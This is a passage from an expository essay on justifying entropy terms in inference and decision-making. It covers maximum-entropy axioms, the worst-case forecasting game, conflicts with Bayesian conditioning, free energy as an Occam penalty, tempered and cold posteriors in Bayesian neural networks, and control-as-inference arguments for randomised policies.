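Shore and Johnson's proof reached a single rule because it assumed more than the axiom of system independence states. It assumed that when the reports about two dice are separate, the joint distribution must be the product of the two individual ones. Ferro and colleagues call this strong system independence. Suppose the red and blue dice each average 4. Under the α = 2 rule, a one has a probability of 9.5 per cent on each die, whether we treat the dice separately or together, so the axiom as stated holds for the individual probabilities. But the rule makes the dice correlated, although neither report mentioned a connection. Its joint distribution gives two ones a probability of only 0.4 per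 cent, while independent dice would give 0.9 per cent.

Critiques such as *Rényi entropy yields artificial biases not in the data and incorrect updating* treat this as a bias with no basis in the data. Jizba and Korbel reply that having no information about an interaction is different from knowing there is no correlation. Their example is quantum entanglement, a correlation between particles that no classical description reproduces. When a particular measured average lies between about 0.41 and 0.5, ordinary maximum entropy predicts entanglement, even though an unentangled state fits the same measurement. Rules with α of at least 2 avoid this false prediction. Ferro and colleagues add that strong independence makes the effective number of states grow exponentially with system size, which is not true of many strongly correlated systems.

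It is hard to see why anyone would want the correlation for two dice in separate rooms. In *Entropic Inference* (2012), the physicist Ariel Caticha defends independence on practical grounds. He argues that science would be impossible if we couldn't study one part of the universe and ignore the rest, so a general method should keep things independent until evidence connects them. That is a good reason to prefer ordinary entropy as a default, but it is also a substantive assumption about how the world divides into parts, and it doesn't follow from consistency alone.

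Johnson and Shore (1983) made another repair to the proof in *Comments on and correction to "Axiomatic derivation of the principle of maximum entropy"*. They acknowledged that their axioms did not yield the result for separate outcomes, and added the requirement that information already consistent with a prior estimate should leave that estimate unchanged. *Learn your entropy from informative data* (2025) proposes a further axiom, that nobody should be able to infer the value of a parameter like α from a uniform distribution. Within the family above, this selects the Rényi entropies, one for each α, so it still doesn't single out ordinary entropy.

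### A game of surprise

A different defence considers the consequences of a bad forecast. *Why maximize entropy?* describes it as a game with God. The forecaster knows the constraint and announces a distribution q. God then picks the real distribution, r, which must satisfy the constraint. The forecaster's loss is −log q(x), the surprisal of an outcome x drawn from r. Flemming Topsøe had published a result of this kind in 1979.

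When q is the maximum-entropy distribution for the die, the surprisal of face i is log Z − βi, or 3.283 − 0.371i. This is linear in i, so its average depends only on the average number of dots, which is 4.5 under every permitted r. The forecaster's expected loss is therefore 1.614 nats, the entropy of q, whichever r God chooses. If the forecaster announces any other distribution, God can choose the maximum-entropy distribution as r, and the expected loss is then 1.614 nats plus the divergence of r from the announcement, which is positive. So announcing the maximum-entropy distribution gives the lowest worst-case expected loss.

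A forecaster who announces the middle row of the die table can lose 1.94 nats on average if the die shows only ones and sixes. Announcing the uniform distribution always loses 1.79 nats, while announcing "only 4 or 5" can lead to an infinite loss.

This result makes the idea of not jumping to conclusions precise, but it depends on the logarithm. If the penalty is based on the squared errors in the probabilities instead, the same reasoning leads to the straight line, because its average penalty is also the same under every permitted r. Peter Grünwald and Philip Dawid showed in 2004 that, under broad conditions, each way of scoring forecasts has its own generalised entropy, and maximising that entropy minimises the worst-case loss. An addendum to *Why maximize entropy?* credits Roger Rosenkrantz with a reason for choosing the logarithm. Among scores that depend only on the probability the forecaster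 gave to the outcome that occurred, the logarithm is roughly the only one that always rewards a forecaster who knows the real distribution for announcing it. The squared-error score also rewards honesty, but it takes the probabilities of the other outcomes into account. Whether a score should do so depends on what the forecast is for.

The argument also assumes that only the worst case matters. A forecaster who thinks some loadings of the die are more likely than others can expect a lower loss by using that opinion.

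### The conflict with conditioning

Bayesians revise their beliefs by conditioning. After learning that something is true, they discard the possibilities in which it is false and rescale the probabilities of the rest. In 1971 Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony argued that maximum entropy does not fit this procedure. A three-sided die illustrates their argument.

With no information, maximum entropy gives each face of a three-sided die a probability of one third. If we then learn that the expected number of dots is 2.5, it gives 0.116, 0.268 and 0.616 to faces 1, 2 and 3. An expected number of 1.5 gives the same probabilities in reverse. Face 2 has a probability of one third only if the expected number is 2, and less otherwise. But someone who will revise by conditioning must have a current probability equal to the average of the probabilities she might end up with, weighted by how likely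 each of them is. Since none of those probabilities for face 2 is above one third, their average can be one third only if she is certain, before learning anything about the die, that the expected number is 2.

Bas van Fraassen's 1981 Judy Benjamin problem has the same structure. A soldier has landed in a region that is half Red territory and half Blue. Each half contains a headquarters area and a second area, and she considers all four areas equally likely. She hears by radio that if she is in Red territory, the odds are three to one that she is in its headquarters area. The message seems to give no information about whether she is in Red or Blue. But if she picks the distribution that fits the message and is closest in KL divergence to her old one, the probability of Blue rises from 50 to 53.3 per cent. Any odds other than even would also have raised it, so she could have predicted the direction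 of the change before hearing the message.

The rise is correct in a different case. Suppose 10,000 soldiers land at random and we learn that exactly three quarters of those in Red are in its headquarters area. Such an uneven split is a coincidence, and it is less improbable in a smaller group, so the most likely number in Red is about 4,670. This counting argument fits that case exactly, but it does not cover an officer who knows how Red territory is laid out and would have sent the message regardless. Maximum entropy gives the same answer in both cases because its input includes the odds but not how the soldier came to hear them. Some defenders think the critics misunderstand the problem itself. *The principle of maximum entropy and a problem in probability kinematics* argues that the critics apply independence assumptions improperly.

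Caticha traces the Friedman and Shimony paradox to a confusion about ignorance. He distinguishes a person who has no idea which quantities matter from one who knows that the average number of dots is the relevant quantity but does not know its value. The uniform distribution suits only the first person. The second should use a Boltzmann distribution with an unknown β, and averaging over β gives the middle face a probability of less than one third from the start, which removes the contradiction. But learning which quantity matters is then no longer a case of conditioning on a fact, so maximum entropy needs some other source for that judgement.

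Teddy Seidenfeld made a related criticism in *Entropy and Uncertainty* (1986). Shalizi credits him with showing that the entropy rule shares the problems of the older principle of insufficient reason, which assigned equal probabilities to possibilities when nothing favoured any of them. Both give answers that depend on how one lists the possibilities, as happened earlier when the list of options included B twice. Jaynes, who invented the entropy rule, conceded in 1968 that it was not enough on its own for continuous quantities, because it was ambiguous in this way. He supplemented it with symmetry arguments that select a reference measure, for instance one that is the same for observers using different units.

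### Where the averages come from

In practice nobody observes an expected value, so the usual procedure sets it equal to the sample average. In *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle* (1996), Uffink found Jaynes's argument for this step unsatisfactory and examined several alternatives. He also argued that whether maximum entropy conflicts with conditioning depends crucially on the choice among them.

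Maximising entropy with the expected value fixed at the sample average can produce complete certainty from one observation, even though the method is meant to prevent overconfidence. If a die is rolled once and comes up six, the sample average is 6, and the only distribution with that expected value gives six a probability of 1.

Caticha agrees that this is a mistake, but blames the user. If we know that the average is the relevant quantity, he recommends treating β as unknown and estimating it from the data by Bayes' rule. The estimated expected value then differs from the sample average by a correction inversely proportional to the number of observations. If we have data but don't know which quantity is relevant, he thinks the method gives no answer. We can compute the average of the rolls, of their squares, of their cubes or of any other function, and nothing indicates which of these averages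 to impose. Imposing all of them doesn't help, because, as Shalizi points out, the result is just the observed frequencies.

In some cases, the usual procedure has a simpler defence. Hsu (2025) proves in *Notes on maximum entropy* that maximising entropy subject to sample averages gives the same distribution as assuming a Boltzmann form and choosing β by maximum likelihood, provided that a best β exists. This gives the procedure a respectable statistical meaning, but it also shows that the procedure assumes a Boltzmann form. Shalizi objects that many real distributions do not have that form. In some models of random networks, for example, a network is nearly always in one of two very different states, and the expected value falls between them. A model fitted to match an observed average can then make the observation itself almost impossible.

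Recent defenders give the maximum entropy principle a narrower role. In *Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, Foley and Scharfenaker (2024) separate two kinds of information. Direct observations update beliefs through the likelihood, by Bayes' rule, while information about expected values restricts the acceptable priors, either exactly or within some tolerance. Jaynes had already used maximum entropy to choose a prior and then Bayes' rule to update it.

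Objective Bayesians go further and treat some form of the principle as a norm of rational belief. Williamson and Landes (2013), in *Objective Bayesianism and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, start from three norms: the strengths of our beliefs should be probabilities, they should match our evidence about physical chances, and they should otherwise be sufficiently even-handed between the possibilities we can express. They derive all three from the aim of minimising worst-case expected loss, which connects their view with the game against God. Like that game, their account depends on the choice of loss. To favour ordinary entropy, they also require that the answer not depend on the language we use to describe the possibilities.

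### From belief to action

Suppose we accept the maximum-entropy answer for the six-sided die, and someone offers a prize for naming the next face correctly. Always naming six wins 34.7 per cent of the time, while choosing a face at random with the believed probabilities wins only 22.8 per cent. Uncertainty about the die gives the player no reason to randomise, just as uncertainty about the soil gave the farmer none.

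The game against God may look like an exception, because there a spread-out answer does earn a better guaranteed result. But the forecaster announces a single distribution and does not pick anything at random. The payment is for stating probabilities well, while most actions have consequences that do not depend on what probabilities anyone stated. (An opponent who can choose the rewards of a policy creates a different problem.)

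The derivation of β is also hard to carry over to the person choosing. An observer who knows only that someone averages a utility of 1.5 when choosing among A, B and C can use maximum entropy to predict that she takes A about 62 per cent of the time. The 1.5 is evidence for the observer, but the person choosing decides her own average and could raise it to 2 by always taking A. She could instead set herself a minimum of 1.5 and choose the policy with the highest entropy, which would be the same Boltzmann distribution the observer predicts, with the same β of 0.83. But she would need to want entropy enough already to give up half a unit of utility for it, and no gap in her knowledge of the options gives her a reason to.

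## Is the entropy term Occam's razor?

One can defend the entropy term as a form of Occam's razor without valuing entropy for its own sake or leaving its weight unspecified. This argument applies when q is a belief about hidden causes. Let z be a possible cause and x the data. For the farmer, z is soil quality and x is last year's yields. The prior p(z) is the probability of the cause before seeing the data, and the likelihood p(x|z) is the probability of the data if z is the cause. Their product is the joint probability p(x,z).

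### Complexity and accuracy

Set the energy of each cause to −log p(x,z) and β to 1. The free energy is then

F(q) = −Σ q(z) log p(x,z) − H(q)

Since log p(x,z) is log p(z) + log p(x|z), and −H(q) is Σ q(z) log q(z), we can regroup the terms:

F(q) = D(q‖p(z)) − Σ q(z) log p(x|z)

The divergence from the prior is called complexity, and the expected log likelihood is called accuracy. Minimising expected energy minus entropy therefore means minimising complexity minus accuracy.

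We can also split the joint probability the other way, into p(z|x) and p(x):

F(q) = D(q‖p(z|x)) − log p(x)

Here p(z|x) is the posterior, the belief that Bayes' rule gives. The divergence is zero when q equals the posterior, so the lowest possible free energy is −log p(x). The model evidence, p(x), is the probability of the data averaged over all causes, weighted by the prior. At the optimum, the log evidence equals accuracy minus complexity.

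Without the complexity term, q would put all its probability on the causes that best fit the data. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, every bias is equally likely at first, and one toss comes up heads. Maximising accuracy alone makes us certain that the coin always lands heads. With the complexity term, the probability of heads on the next toss is two thirds.

### Why a flexible model can lose

David MacKay argued in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor* (2003) that Bayesian reasoning automatically contains Occam's razor. A model's probabilities for all possible data sets add up to 1. A flexible model spreads this total over more data sets, so each usually gets less.

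Ten coin tosses can produce 1,024 sequences. If the coin is fair, each has a probability of 1/1,024. If the coin instead has an unknown bias with a uniform prior, every number of heads from 0 to 10 has a probability of 1/11, which is shared equally among the sequences with that number of heads.

The flexible model gives each of the 252 sequences with five heads a probability of 1/2,772, so the evidence favours the fair coin by 2.7 to 1. Only 45 sequences have eight heads, so each gets 1/495, and the evidence favours the flexible model by 2.1 to 1. The fair coin has more evidence whenever the number of heads is from three to seven.

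| Given sequence | Fair coin: log evidence | Unknown bias: accuracy | Unknown bias: complexity | Unknown bias: log evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 heads in 10 | −6.931 | −7.365 | 0.562 | −7.927 |
| 8 heads in 10 | −6.931 | −5.456 | 0.749 | −6.205 |

The fair-coin model has no unknown quantity, so its complexity is zero and its accuracy equals its log evidence. With five heads, the flexible model has higher complexity and also lower accuracy, because its posterior still includes biases that fit less well than one half. With eight heads, the flexible model's accuracy is higher by 1.475 nats, which is more than its complexity of 0.749 nats, so its log evidence is higher.

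Even if we consider both models equally likely beforehand, the comparison favours the simpler one, the fair coin, when both fit the data about equally well.

MacKay splits the evidence slightly differently, into the product of the likelihood at the best-fitting parameter value and an "Occam factor" below 1. For one parameter with a uniform prior, this factor is roughly the width of the posterior divided by the width of the prior. For eight heads in ten, the best-fitting bias is 0.8, which gives the sequence a probability of 0.0067. The evidence is 0.0020, so the Occam factor is 0.30 and its logarithm is −1.20. Of this loss of 1.20, 0.75 is complexity and 0.45 is the accuracy we lose by not knowing the bias exactly.

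### Bits back

The same quantity can be read as the length of a message. An efficient code needs −log p nats, or −log₂ p bits, to send an item of probability p. In 1993 Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, used this to stop neural networks from fitting noise. In their setup, a sender has the inputs and correct outputs for every training case, and a receiver has only the inputs. The sender transmits the network's weights, which are the adjustable numbers it learns, and then the network's errors, so that the receiver can work out the correct outputs. Hinton and van Camp looked for the network with the shortest total message.

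Sending every weight precisely is wasteful if slightly different values would work just as well. Their solution was to learn a distribution q over the weights and to communicate it as follows:

1. The sender uses a string of random bits to draw precise weights w from q.
2. The sender transmits w with a code based on an agreed prior p0, which costs −log p0(w).
3. The sender transmits the errors made with these weights, which costs −log p(x|w).
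4. The receiver now knows the correct outputs, runs the same learning algorithm and obtains q. Knowing both q and w, the receiver can recover the random bits, which amount to −log q(w).

The random bits could have been another message that the sender wanted to transmit anyway, so they do not count towards the message length. The average number of these bits is the entropy of q, so the net length is expected energy minus entropy.

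A small example shows why the recovered bits can be subtracted from the message length. Suppose four hypotheses are equally likely, so naming one takes 2 bits. Two of them give the data a probability of 1/32, so sending the data under either takes 5 bits. The other two give it probability zero. Naming a usable hypothesis and sending the data therefore takes 7 bits, but the sender can use the choice between the two usable hypotheses to convey one bit of another message. The net length is 6 bits. This matches the evidence, which is 2 × 1/4 × 1/32 = 1/64, because −log₂(1/64) = 6.

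Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, trace the idea to Wallace in 1990. MacKay finds description lengths useful for teaching but sees no advantage in them over working directly with probabilities. Description lengths do make it easy to see why the entropy term has a weight of one, because each recovered bit offsets exactly one transmitted bit.

### Simplicity depends on the prior

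Complexity measures how far a belief has moved from the prior. This distance measures simplicity only if the prior favours simple hypotheses, or at least does not favour complicated ones.

MacKay's example is the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. The rule "add 4" fits it perfectly, but so does replacing each number x with −x³/11 + 9x²/11 + 23/11. To compare the two rules, MacKay lets the starting number and the amount added be any whole numbers from −50 to 50. For the cubic rule, the three coefficients can be any fractions with numerators in the same range and denominators up to 50. The sequence then has a probability of about 0.0001 under the addition model and 2.5 × 10⁻¹² under the cubic model, which favours addition by about forty million to one.

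This result depends on spreading the cubic model's prior over many coefficients. A cubic model with the right three coefficients built in would leave only the starting number unknown. Its evidence would be 1/101, and it would beat the addition model by 101 to 1, though its formula is no simpler than before. One could reasonably object that such a specific model was very improbable to begin with, but that is a judgement about the model's prior probability, which minimising free energy does not supply. MacKay accepts that his figures depend on subjective assumptions and says that inference without assumptions is impossible.

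Hinton and van Camp had the same problem in practice. Good weights take many bits to transmit under a badly chosen prior, so they let the data determine the prior's mean and variance. They called the result "a funny kind of prior" and ignored the few bits needed to transmit those two numbers.

The Occam reading is prominent in active inference. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) make it a tenet that accounts of the world should be accurate but also "as simple as possible". They write free energy both as expected energy minus entropy and as complexity minus accuracy. Later they describe low complexity as complying with prior beliefs, which describes the mathematics more exactly.

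Whyte, Corcoran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference*, describe complexity as a penalty on the size of belief updates. They argue that an organism without it would fit its beliefs to noise and have to revise them constantly. The single coin toss supports them, since accuracy alone led to certainty after one observation. But some large updates are correct. Someone who is 99 per cent sure that a coin has two heads, and then sees it land tails, should abandon that belief completely. This update has a complexity of 4.6 nats, and Bayes' rule requires it. In Friston and colleagues' main definition, q already equals the posterior, so the balance between complexity and accuracy just describes Bayes' rule.

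The argument does not carry over to a policy. For the three options with utilities 2, 1 and 0, "always take A" is a very short instruction and requires no randomness. The Boltzmann policy at β = 1 takes longer to state and uses an average of 1.2 random bits per choice. A broad belief takes few net bits to transmit because the receiver can recover the random bits after decoding the data. A policy has utilities instead of data, so it has no likelihood term unless we choose to treat utility as a log probability, as active inference does with its "expected free energy". A KL penalty also doesn't favour simple policies in general, since it will keep an agent close to an elaborate habit just as readily as to a plain one. MacKay separates inference, which assigns probabilities to hypotheses, from decision theory, which then uses them to choose the action with the lowest expected loss.

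### Changing the weight

For beliefs, the Occam reading requires a weight of exactly one, and any other value departs from Bayes' rule. Yet researchers often change the weight in two ways.

Statisticians usually raise only the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate. The resulting "tempered" posterior, proportional to p(z)·p(x|z)^η, minimises (complexity/η) − accuracy. A learning rate below 1 gives complexity more weight and keeps the belief closer to the prior.

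Neural network researchers often raise the whole joint probability to the power 1/T, for some temperature T. The resulting distribution minimises expected energy minus T times the entropy. When T is below 1, the entropy has less weight and the distribution is called a cold posterior.

The two methods agree when the prior is uniform and η equals 1/T. For the coin that came up heads eight times in ten, the ordinary posterior gives a 75 per cent probability of heads on the next toss. A learning rate of 0.4 has the same effect as seeing 3.2 heads in 4 tosses, and lowers this probability to 70 per cent. A temperature of 0.1 has the same effect as seeing 80 heads in 100 tosses, and raises the probability from 75 to 79 per cent.

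### Regression with easy points

Grünwald and van Ommen found a case where a weight of one works badly (*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, 2014; shortened journal version, 2017). They studied linear regression, which models an outcome as a weighted sum of measurements plus random noise. In their simulated data, only four of the 50 measurements affected the outcome, and the method had to infer how many to include.

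Every model assumed the same amount of noise at every data point, but a coin toss decided whether each point was noisy or "easy". At an easy point, all the measurements and the outcome were exactly zero. These points lay exactly where the correct model predicts, and the four-measurement model was still the best one available, so one might expect the easy points to do no harm.

Instead, ordinary Bayesian updating moved towards models with far more than four measurements. Its predictions had large squared errors, and it underestimated those errors. It recovered only with very large samples, and it needed even more data when there were 100 measurements to choose from. When the assumption about noise was correct, the same method performed very well, even with extra measurements to choose from. So the automatic Occam's razor depended on the model being right.

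Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy, SafeBayes, learns η from the data. For each of several values of η, it predicts each data point from the earlier ones. It computes the point's surprisal under each hypothesis separately, averages these surprisals over the posterior, and keeps the η with the lowest total across all points. In a version of the experiment with curves and 100 data points, it chose an η of about 0.4, which multiplies the weight of complexity by 2.5. SafeBayes did far better than ordinary updating when the model was wrong, and only slightly worse when it was right.

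The best weight also depended on the purpose of the prediction. Ordinary updating did well when forecasts were scored by the surprisal of the outcome. By averaging over many complicated models, it could match the uneven noise, giving a narrow forecast at the easy points and wider forecasts elsewhere, which no single model in the set could do. But its average prediction was worse. Grünwald and van Ommen describe their test as "evilly chosen" and leave open how often real data cause the same problem.

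A more general argument supports a learning rate below 1 when the data may be slightly corrupted. One can condition on the true data being close to the recorded data, rather than exactly equal to it. *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (2026) reviews a result that, with large samples, this is approximately the same as tempering with a power that depends on the sample size.

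### Cold posteriors

Experiments with neural networks pointed in the opposite direction. MacKay (1991), in *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*, proposed using the evidence to compare network designs. Later researchers hoped that averaging over the posterior would also improve predictions. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, tested this with one network that classified small images and another that classified film reviews as positive or negative.

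At a temperature of 1, the averaged predictions were worse than those of a single network trained in the usual way. For the images, they improved greatly once the temperature was below 0.1 and were still better at 0.0001. For the film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. A temperature of 0.0001 amounts to counting every training image 10,000 times while also sharpening the prior. Wenzel and colleagues found that many earlier researchers had made similar adjustments. Some had reduced the weight of the KL term to between 0.001 and 0.00001, and one group had cooled its posterior through a programming mistake.

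*Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) replied that tempering is a well-known statistical practice and cited SafeBayes as an example. But SafeBayes usually gives the data less weight than Bayes' rule does, while a cold posterior gives them more, so the example supports changing the data's weight but not increasing it.

When Wenzel and colleagues generated data from the model and prior, a temperature of 1 worked best, as theory requires. They also checked their sampling method and concluded it was accurate enough, so they mainly suspected the prior. A network drawn at random from it tended to assign nearly all images to the same few classes, which we wouldn't expect of a sensible classifier. But making the prior wider or narrower did not remove the effect.

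*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) instead attributed the benefit of cold posteriors to data augmentation, the practice of training on flipped or cropped versions of the same images. It found that cold posteriors were largely unnecessary without augmentation and could make predictions worse. Augmentation cannot explain every case, because Wenzel and colleagues' film-review network had a standard likelihood and still predicted better with a cold posterior.

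Work from 2025 and 2026 points to several causes. *Priors Matter* (2025) found that agents learning simple video games scored higher at lower temperatures, and treated misspecified priors as the problem to fix. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) showed that cooling can help even when the prior and likelihood are correct. The cause is the mean-field approximation, which treats every weight as independent under q.

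Suppose two inputs are always equal, so the prediction depends only on the sum of their weights. The data determine the sum closely but give no information about the difference. A q that treats the weights as independent cannot represent both facts. With plenty of data, the best such q greatly understates the uncertainty about the difference but gives the sum about twice the correct variance. Lowering the temperature to one half corrects the predictions for inputs like those in the training data. Odgers and colleagues found that a temperature above 1 can work better for inputs that differ from the training data.

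Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, compared seven approximation methods and four families of priors on three image datasets, without data augmentation. The choice of method made a large difference and the choice of prior made little. Mean-field methods gained most from cooling, while methods that average a group of networks were much less sensitive to temperature. The study covered only simple priors with fixed settings. Cheng and colleagues also cite earlier work with a slower sampling method, in which priors that allow more extreme weights reduced the cold posterior effect.

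When cooling compensates for a poor approximation, it doesn't count against an entropy weight of one, because the exact posterior would have predicted well without cooling. Errors in the prior or likelihood are a more serious problem for the Occam reading, because even an exact calculation with a weight of one can then predict poorly.

### Choosing another weight

We can know that a weight of 1 is wrong without knowing which weight is right. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) points out that a single learning rate η cannot generally correct the uncertainty about every parameter. A wrong model can make some estimates look too certain and others not certain enough, but raising or lowering η shifts the certainty of all of them in the same direction.

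The data cannot always determine the learning rate η, either. One recent proposal chooses η by checking whether data simulated from the tempered posterior resemble the real data. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that this check cannot distinguish between learning rates at all in a standard linear model with bell-shaped noise.

*Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) describes a further difficulty, which is that predictions become insensitive to the learning rate η as data accumulate. After 8,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, the probability of another head is 79.99 per cent with η = 1 and 79.94 per cent with η = 0.1. Testing both on new tosses would therefore give almost no evidence about which to use, although the posterior is about three times as wide with η = 0.1.

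## Why should an agent match a target instead of maximising?

Maximum entropy and Occam's razor apply most naturally to beliefs, and neither gives an agent a reason to randomise its choices. Another defence is that the entropy term needs no separate justification if the agent aims to make its choices follow a target distribution p*. The objective is then D(q‖p*), and expanding it gives the entropy term. An agent that always took the best option would miss this target. But one can convert any target into utilities and back, so the algebra doesn't establish that an agent has this aim. A complete defence would also have to explain why the agent should want its choices to follow that particular distribution.

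### Guessing in proportion

Suppose one of two lights comes on in each trial, the left one 70 per cent of the time and the right one 30 per cent, with no pattern. A person earns a point for each correct guess about which light will come on. One strategy, which psychologists call probability matching, is to guess left 70 per cent of the time and right 30 per cent. Its guesses are correct with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58 per cent, whereas always guessing left is correct 70 per cent of the time.

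In *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Eysenbach and Levine (2019) collect reports of probability matching in ants, bees, fish, ducks, pigeons and humans. Older children and adults match more often than young children do, so matching isn't just a sign of immaturity. In one comparison, Yale students nearly always matched, while rats almost always chose the better option. Eysenbach and Levine consider the root cause of matching an open problem.

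They also treat matching as equivalent to maximising reward plus entropy, but this depends on what counts as the reward. If the utility of a guess is its chance of being correct, the Boltzmann policy matches a 70/30 event when β is 2.12. With the same β, it guesses a 90/10 event in the proportions 84/16. The policy matches in every such task only if the utility is the logarithm of the event's probability and β is 1, whereas the experimenter pays for correct guesses.

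Some of the animal evidence doesn't require a preference for matching. Groups of animals often spread out in proportion to the food available. If 70 pieces of bread land at one end of a pond and 30 at the other, seven ducks at the first end and three at the second get ten pieces each. A duck that changed ends would get fewer, so each duck is already maximising the food it gets.

In *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021) propose that individuals who match are minimising a divergence. They accept that matching earns less reward in simple, unchanging tasks, but argue that the extra exploration can help in a changing world. They also cite an older suggestion that people who match are looking for patterns. If the lights followed a repeating sequence, a person who discovered it would always guess correctly,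 and so would guess left exactly 70 per cent of the time.

Searching for patterns is a plausible explanation, but it is a way of earning more points, so expected utility already accounts for it. Exploration explains less in this task, because the person sees which light comes on no matter what she guesses. The divergence explanation also needs a suitable target for every task. If the target is a distribution over winning and losing, a person who matches must want to win exactly 58 per cent of the time in the 70/30 task, and 82 per cent of the time in a 90/10 task.

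### Success as an observation

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, derives the target instead of assuming that the agent wants one. The approach, called control as inference, adds an event named "success" to the model of the world. The probability of success after taking action a in state s is defined as exp(r(s,a)), where r is the reward. This is a valid probability only if no reward is above zero, but subtracting the highest reward from all of them ensures that. Levine admits that the definition may look "peculiar and arbitrary" at first.

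If options A, B and C have utilities 2, 1 and 0, their rewards after the subtraction are 0, −1 and −2, so they succeed with probabilities of 100, 37 and 14 per cent. Suppose someone picks an option uniformly at random, and we learn that she succeeded. By Bayes' rule, the probabilities that she picked A, B and C are 67, 24 and 9 per cent. This is the Boltzmann distribution at β = 1, which control as inference uses as the agent's policy.

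The calculation is correct, but it is about someone who chose at random. An agent that follows the resulting policy succeeds 77 per cent of the time, while one that always takes A succeeds every time. So wanting to succeed is not a reason to adopt the policy.

The same construction works for tasks with several steps. A trajectory τ is a whole sequence of states and actions, and R(τ) is its total reward. Let p0(τ) be the probability of the trajectory if the agent picks actions by some default rule, usually uniformly at random. Given success at every step, the probability of the trajectory is

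p*(τ) = p0(τ) exp(R(τ))/Z

where Z is the probability of success under the default rule. Now let q(τ) be the distribution over trajectories that the agent's policy produces. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, so

log Z = log Σ q(τ) [p0(τ) exp(R(τ))/q(τ)] ≥ Σ q(τ) [R(τ) − log(q(τ)/p0(τ))]

Both q(τ) and p0(τ) contain the world's transition probabilities, which cancel in the ratio and leave only the action probabilities. With a uniform default, the right-hand side is therefore the expected reward plus the expected entropy of the policy at each step, minus a constant. This is the entropy-regularised objective, derived as a lower bound on the log probability of success. Variational Bayes uses the same bound for beliefs.

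The entropy term has a weight of 1 here only because the definition of success used exp(r). Levine notes that exp(r/α) would give it a weight of α. Choosing β therefore means deciding how often an inferior option counts as a success. At β = 10, for example, option B counts as a success about once in 22,000 attempts.

### Luck and the lower bound

When chance affects the outcome, we can also infer from someone's success that she was probably lucky. Suppose a safe action has a reward of −1, while a gamble has a reward of 0 or −10 with equal probability. The safe action succeeds 37 per cent of the time and the gamble just over 50 per cent. If someone chose between them at random and succeeded, the probability that she gambled is 58 per cent. An agent that chose its actions according to this posterior would gamble more often than not, although the gamble's average reward is −5.

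Levine explains that such an agent behaves as if it had some control over the outcome of the gamble. He solves this by letting q change only the policy and keeping the world's transition probabilities fixed, as in the derivation above. The best policy then gambles only 1.8 per cent of the time.

Eysenbach and Levine object that this solution undermines the original motivation. If success is the goal, the agent should maximise the probability of success directly. The logarithm of that probability is log E[exp(R)], averaged over the trajectories the agent's policy produces. When rewards vary little, this is roughly the mean reward plus half the variance, so maximising it is risk-seeking. In the example, an agent that maximises it takes the gamble every time. It also contains no entropy bonus, so the agent chooses A every time when the options are A, B and C. Both the neutral attitude to risk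 and the randomness come from maximising a lower bound instead of the probability of success. Eysenbach and Levine think that having to restrict an algorithm to the bound suggests we never wanted to maximise the probability of success.

Levine interprets the agent as finding the closest match to p* that it can reach by controlling only its actions. This is coherent, but it assumes that the agent should match p*, and the idea of success was supposed to justify that assumption. Many researchers also don't seem to want the random policy for its own sake. Eysenbach and Levine point out that many papers train an agent with an entropy bonus and then test a deterministic version of its policy.

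The random policy can help the agent explore, but Millidge and colleagues argue that it is too slow when there are many possible actions and few rewards. It doesn't direct the agent towards what the agent knows least about. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) recommends a modification called K-learning, which it relates to Thompson sampling. In Thompson sampling, an agent draws a hypothesis at random from its beliefs and acts as if it were true.

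### Matching outcomes or reaching them

A target can also describe outcomes instead of actions. Friston's theory of active inference starts from homeostasis, such as keeping blood sugar within a healthy range. The agent has a desired distribution p_des over what it will observe, which gives healthy levels a high probability.

Millidge and colleagues distinguish two ways of using such a distribution. An evidence objective chooses the action a that maximises the average of log p_des(o) over the outcomes o the agent expects. A divergence objective minimises D(q(o|a)‖p_des), where q(o|a) is the agent's prediction. Written out, this is

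D(q(o|a)‖p_des) = −⟨log p_des(o)⟩ − H(o)

The divergence objective therefore adds a bonus for the entropy of outcomes. Millidge and colleagues tested both objectives on a desired distribution with two peaks. The evidence objective put nearly all the probability in a narrow spike at the higher peak, while the divergence objective reproduced the whole distribution.

Gottwald and Braun ask whether an agent should match the desired distribution or merely reach outcomes that have high probability under it. The answer depends on where the distribution came from. If it records the blood sugar levels of healthy animals, some of its spread may come from imperfect control, and an animal that could hold its level at the best value would have no reason to reproduce those errors. But a composer who wants a playlist to be 70 per cent slow pieces and 30 per cent fast ones would be dissatisfied with only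 slow pieces. A utility assigned to each piece separately doesn't capture this preference for a mixture.

The entropy of outcomes also differs from the entropy of a policy. An agent that always pulls the same lever has a policy entropy of zero, but the lever's effects may be very unpredictable. Millidge and colleagues show that the entropy of outcomes has two parts:

H(o) = information that o gives about hidden states + average entropy of o given the hidden state

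The first part encourages the agent to seek information, which they consider the main advantage of divergence objectives. But the second part rewards noise. An agent with no preference between outcomes would value a fair coin toss as much as a test that settled a question about the world with two equally likely answers.

### Expected free energy

Active inference scores actions by their expected free energy, G, which removes the reward for noise. For the simple case that Gottwald and Braun analyse, it is

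G(a) = D(q(o|a)‖p_des) + average entropy of o given the hidden state

The second term is called ambiguity. Substituting the two equations above shows that G also equals −⟨log p_des(o)⟩ minus the expected information gain. An agent that minimises G therefore seeks both desirable outcomes and information.

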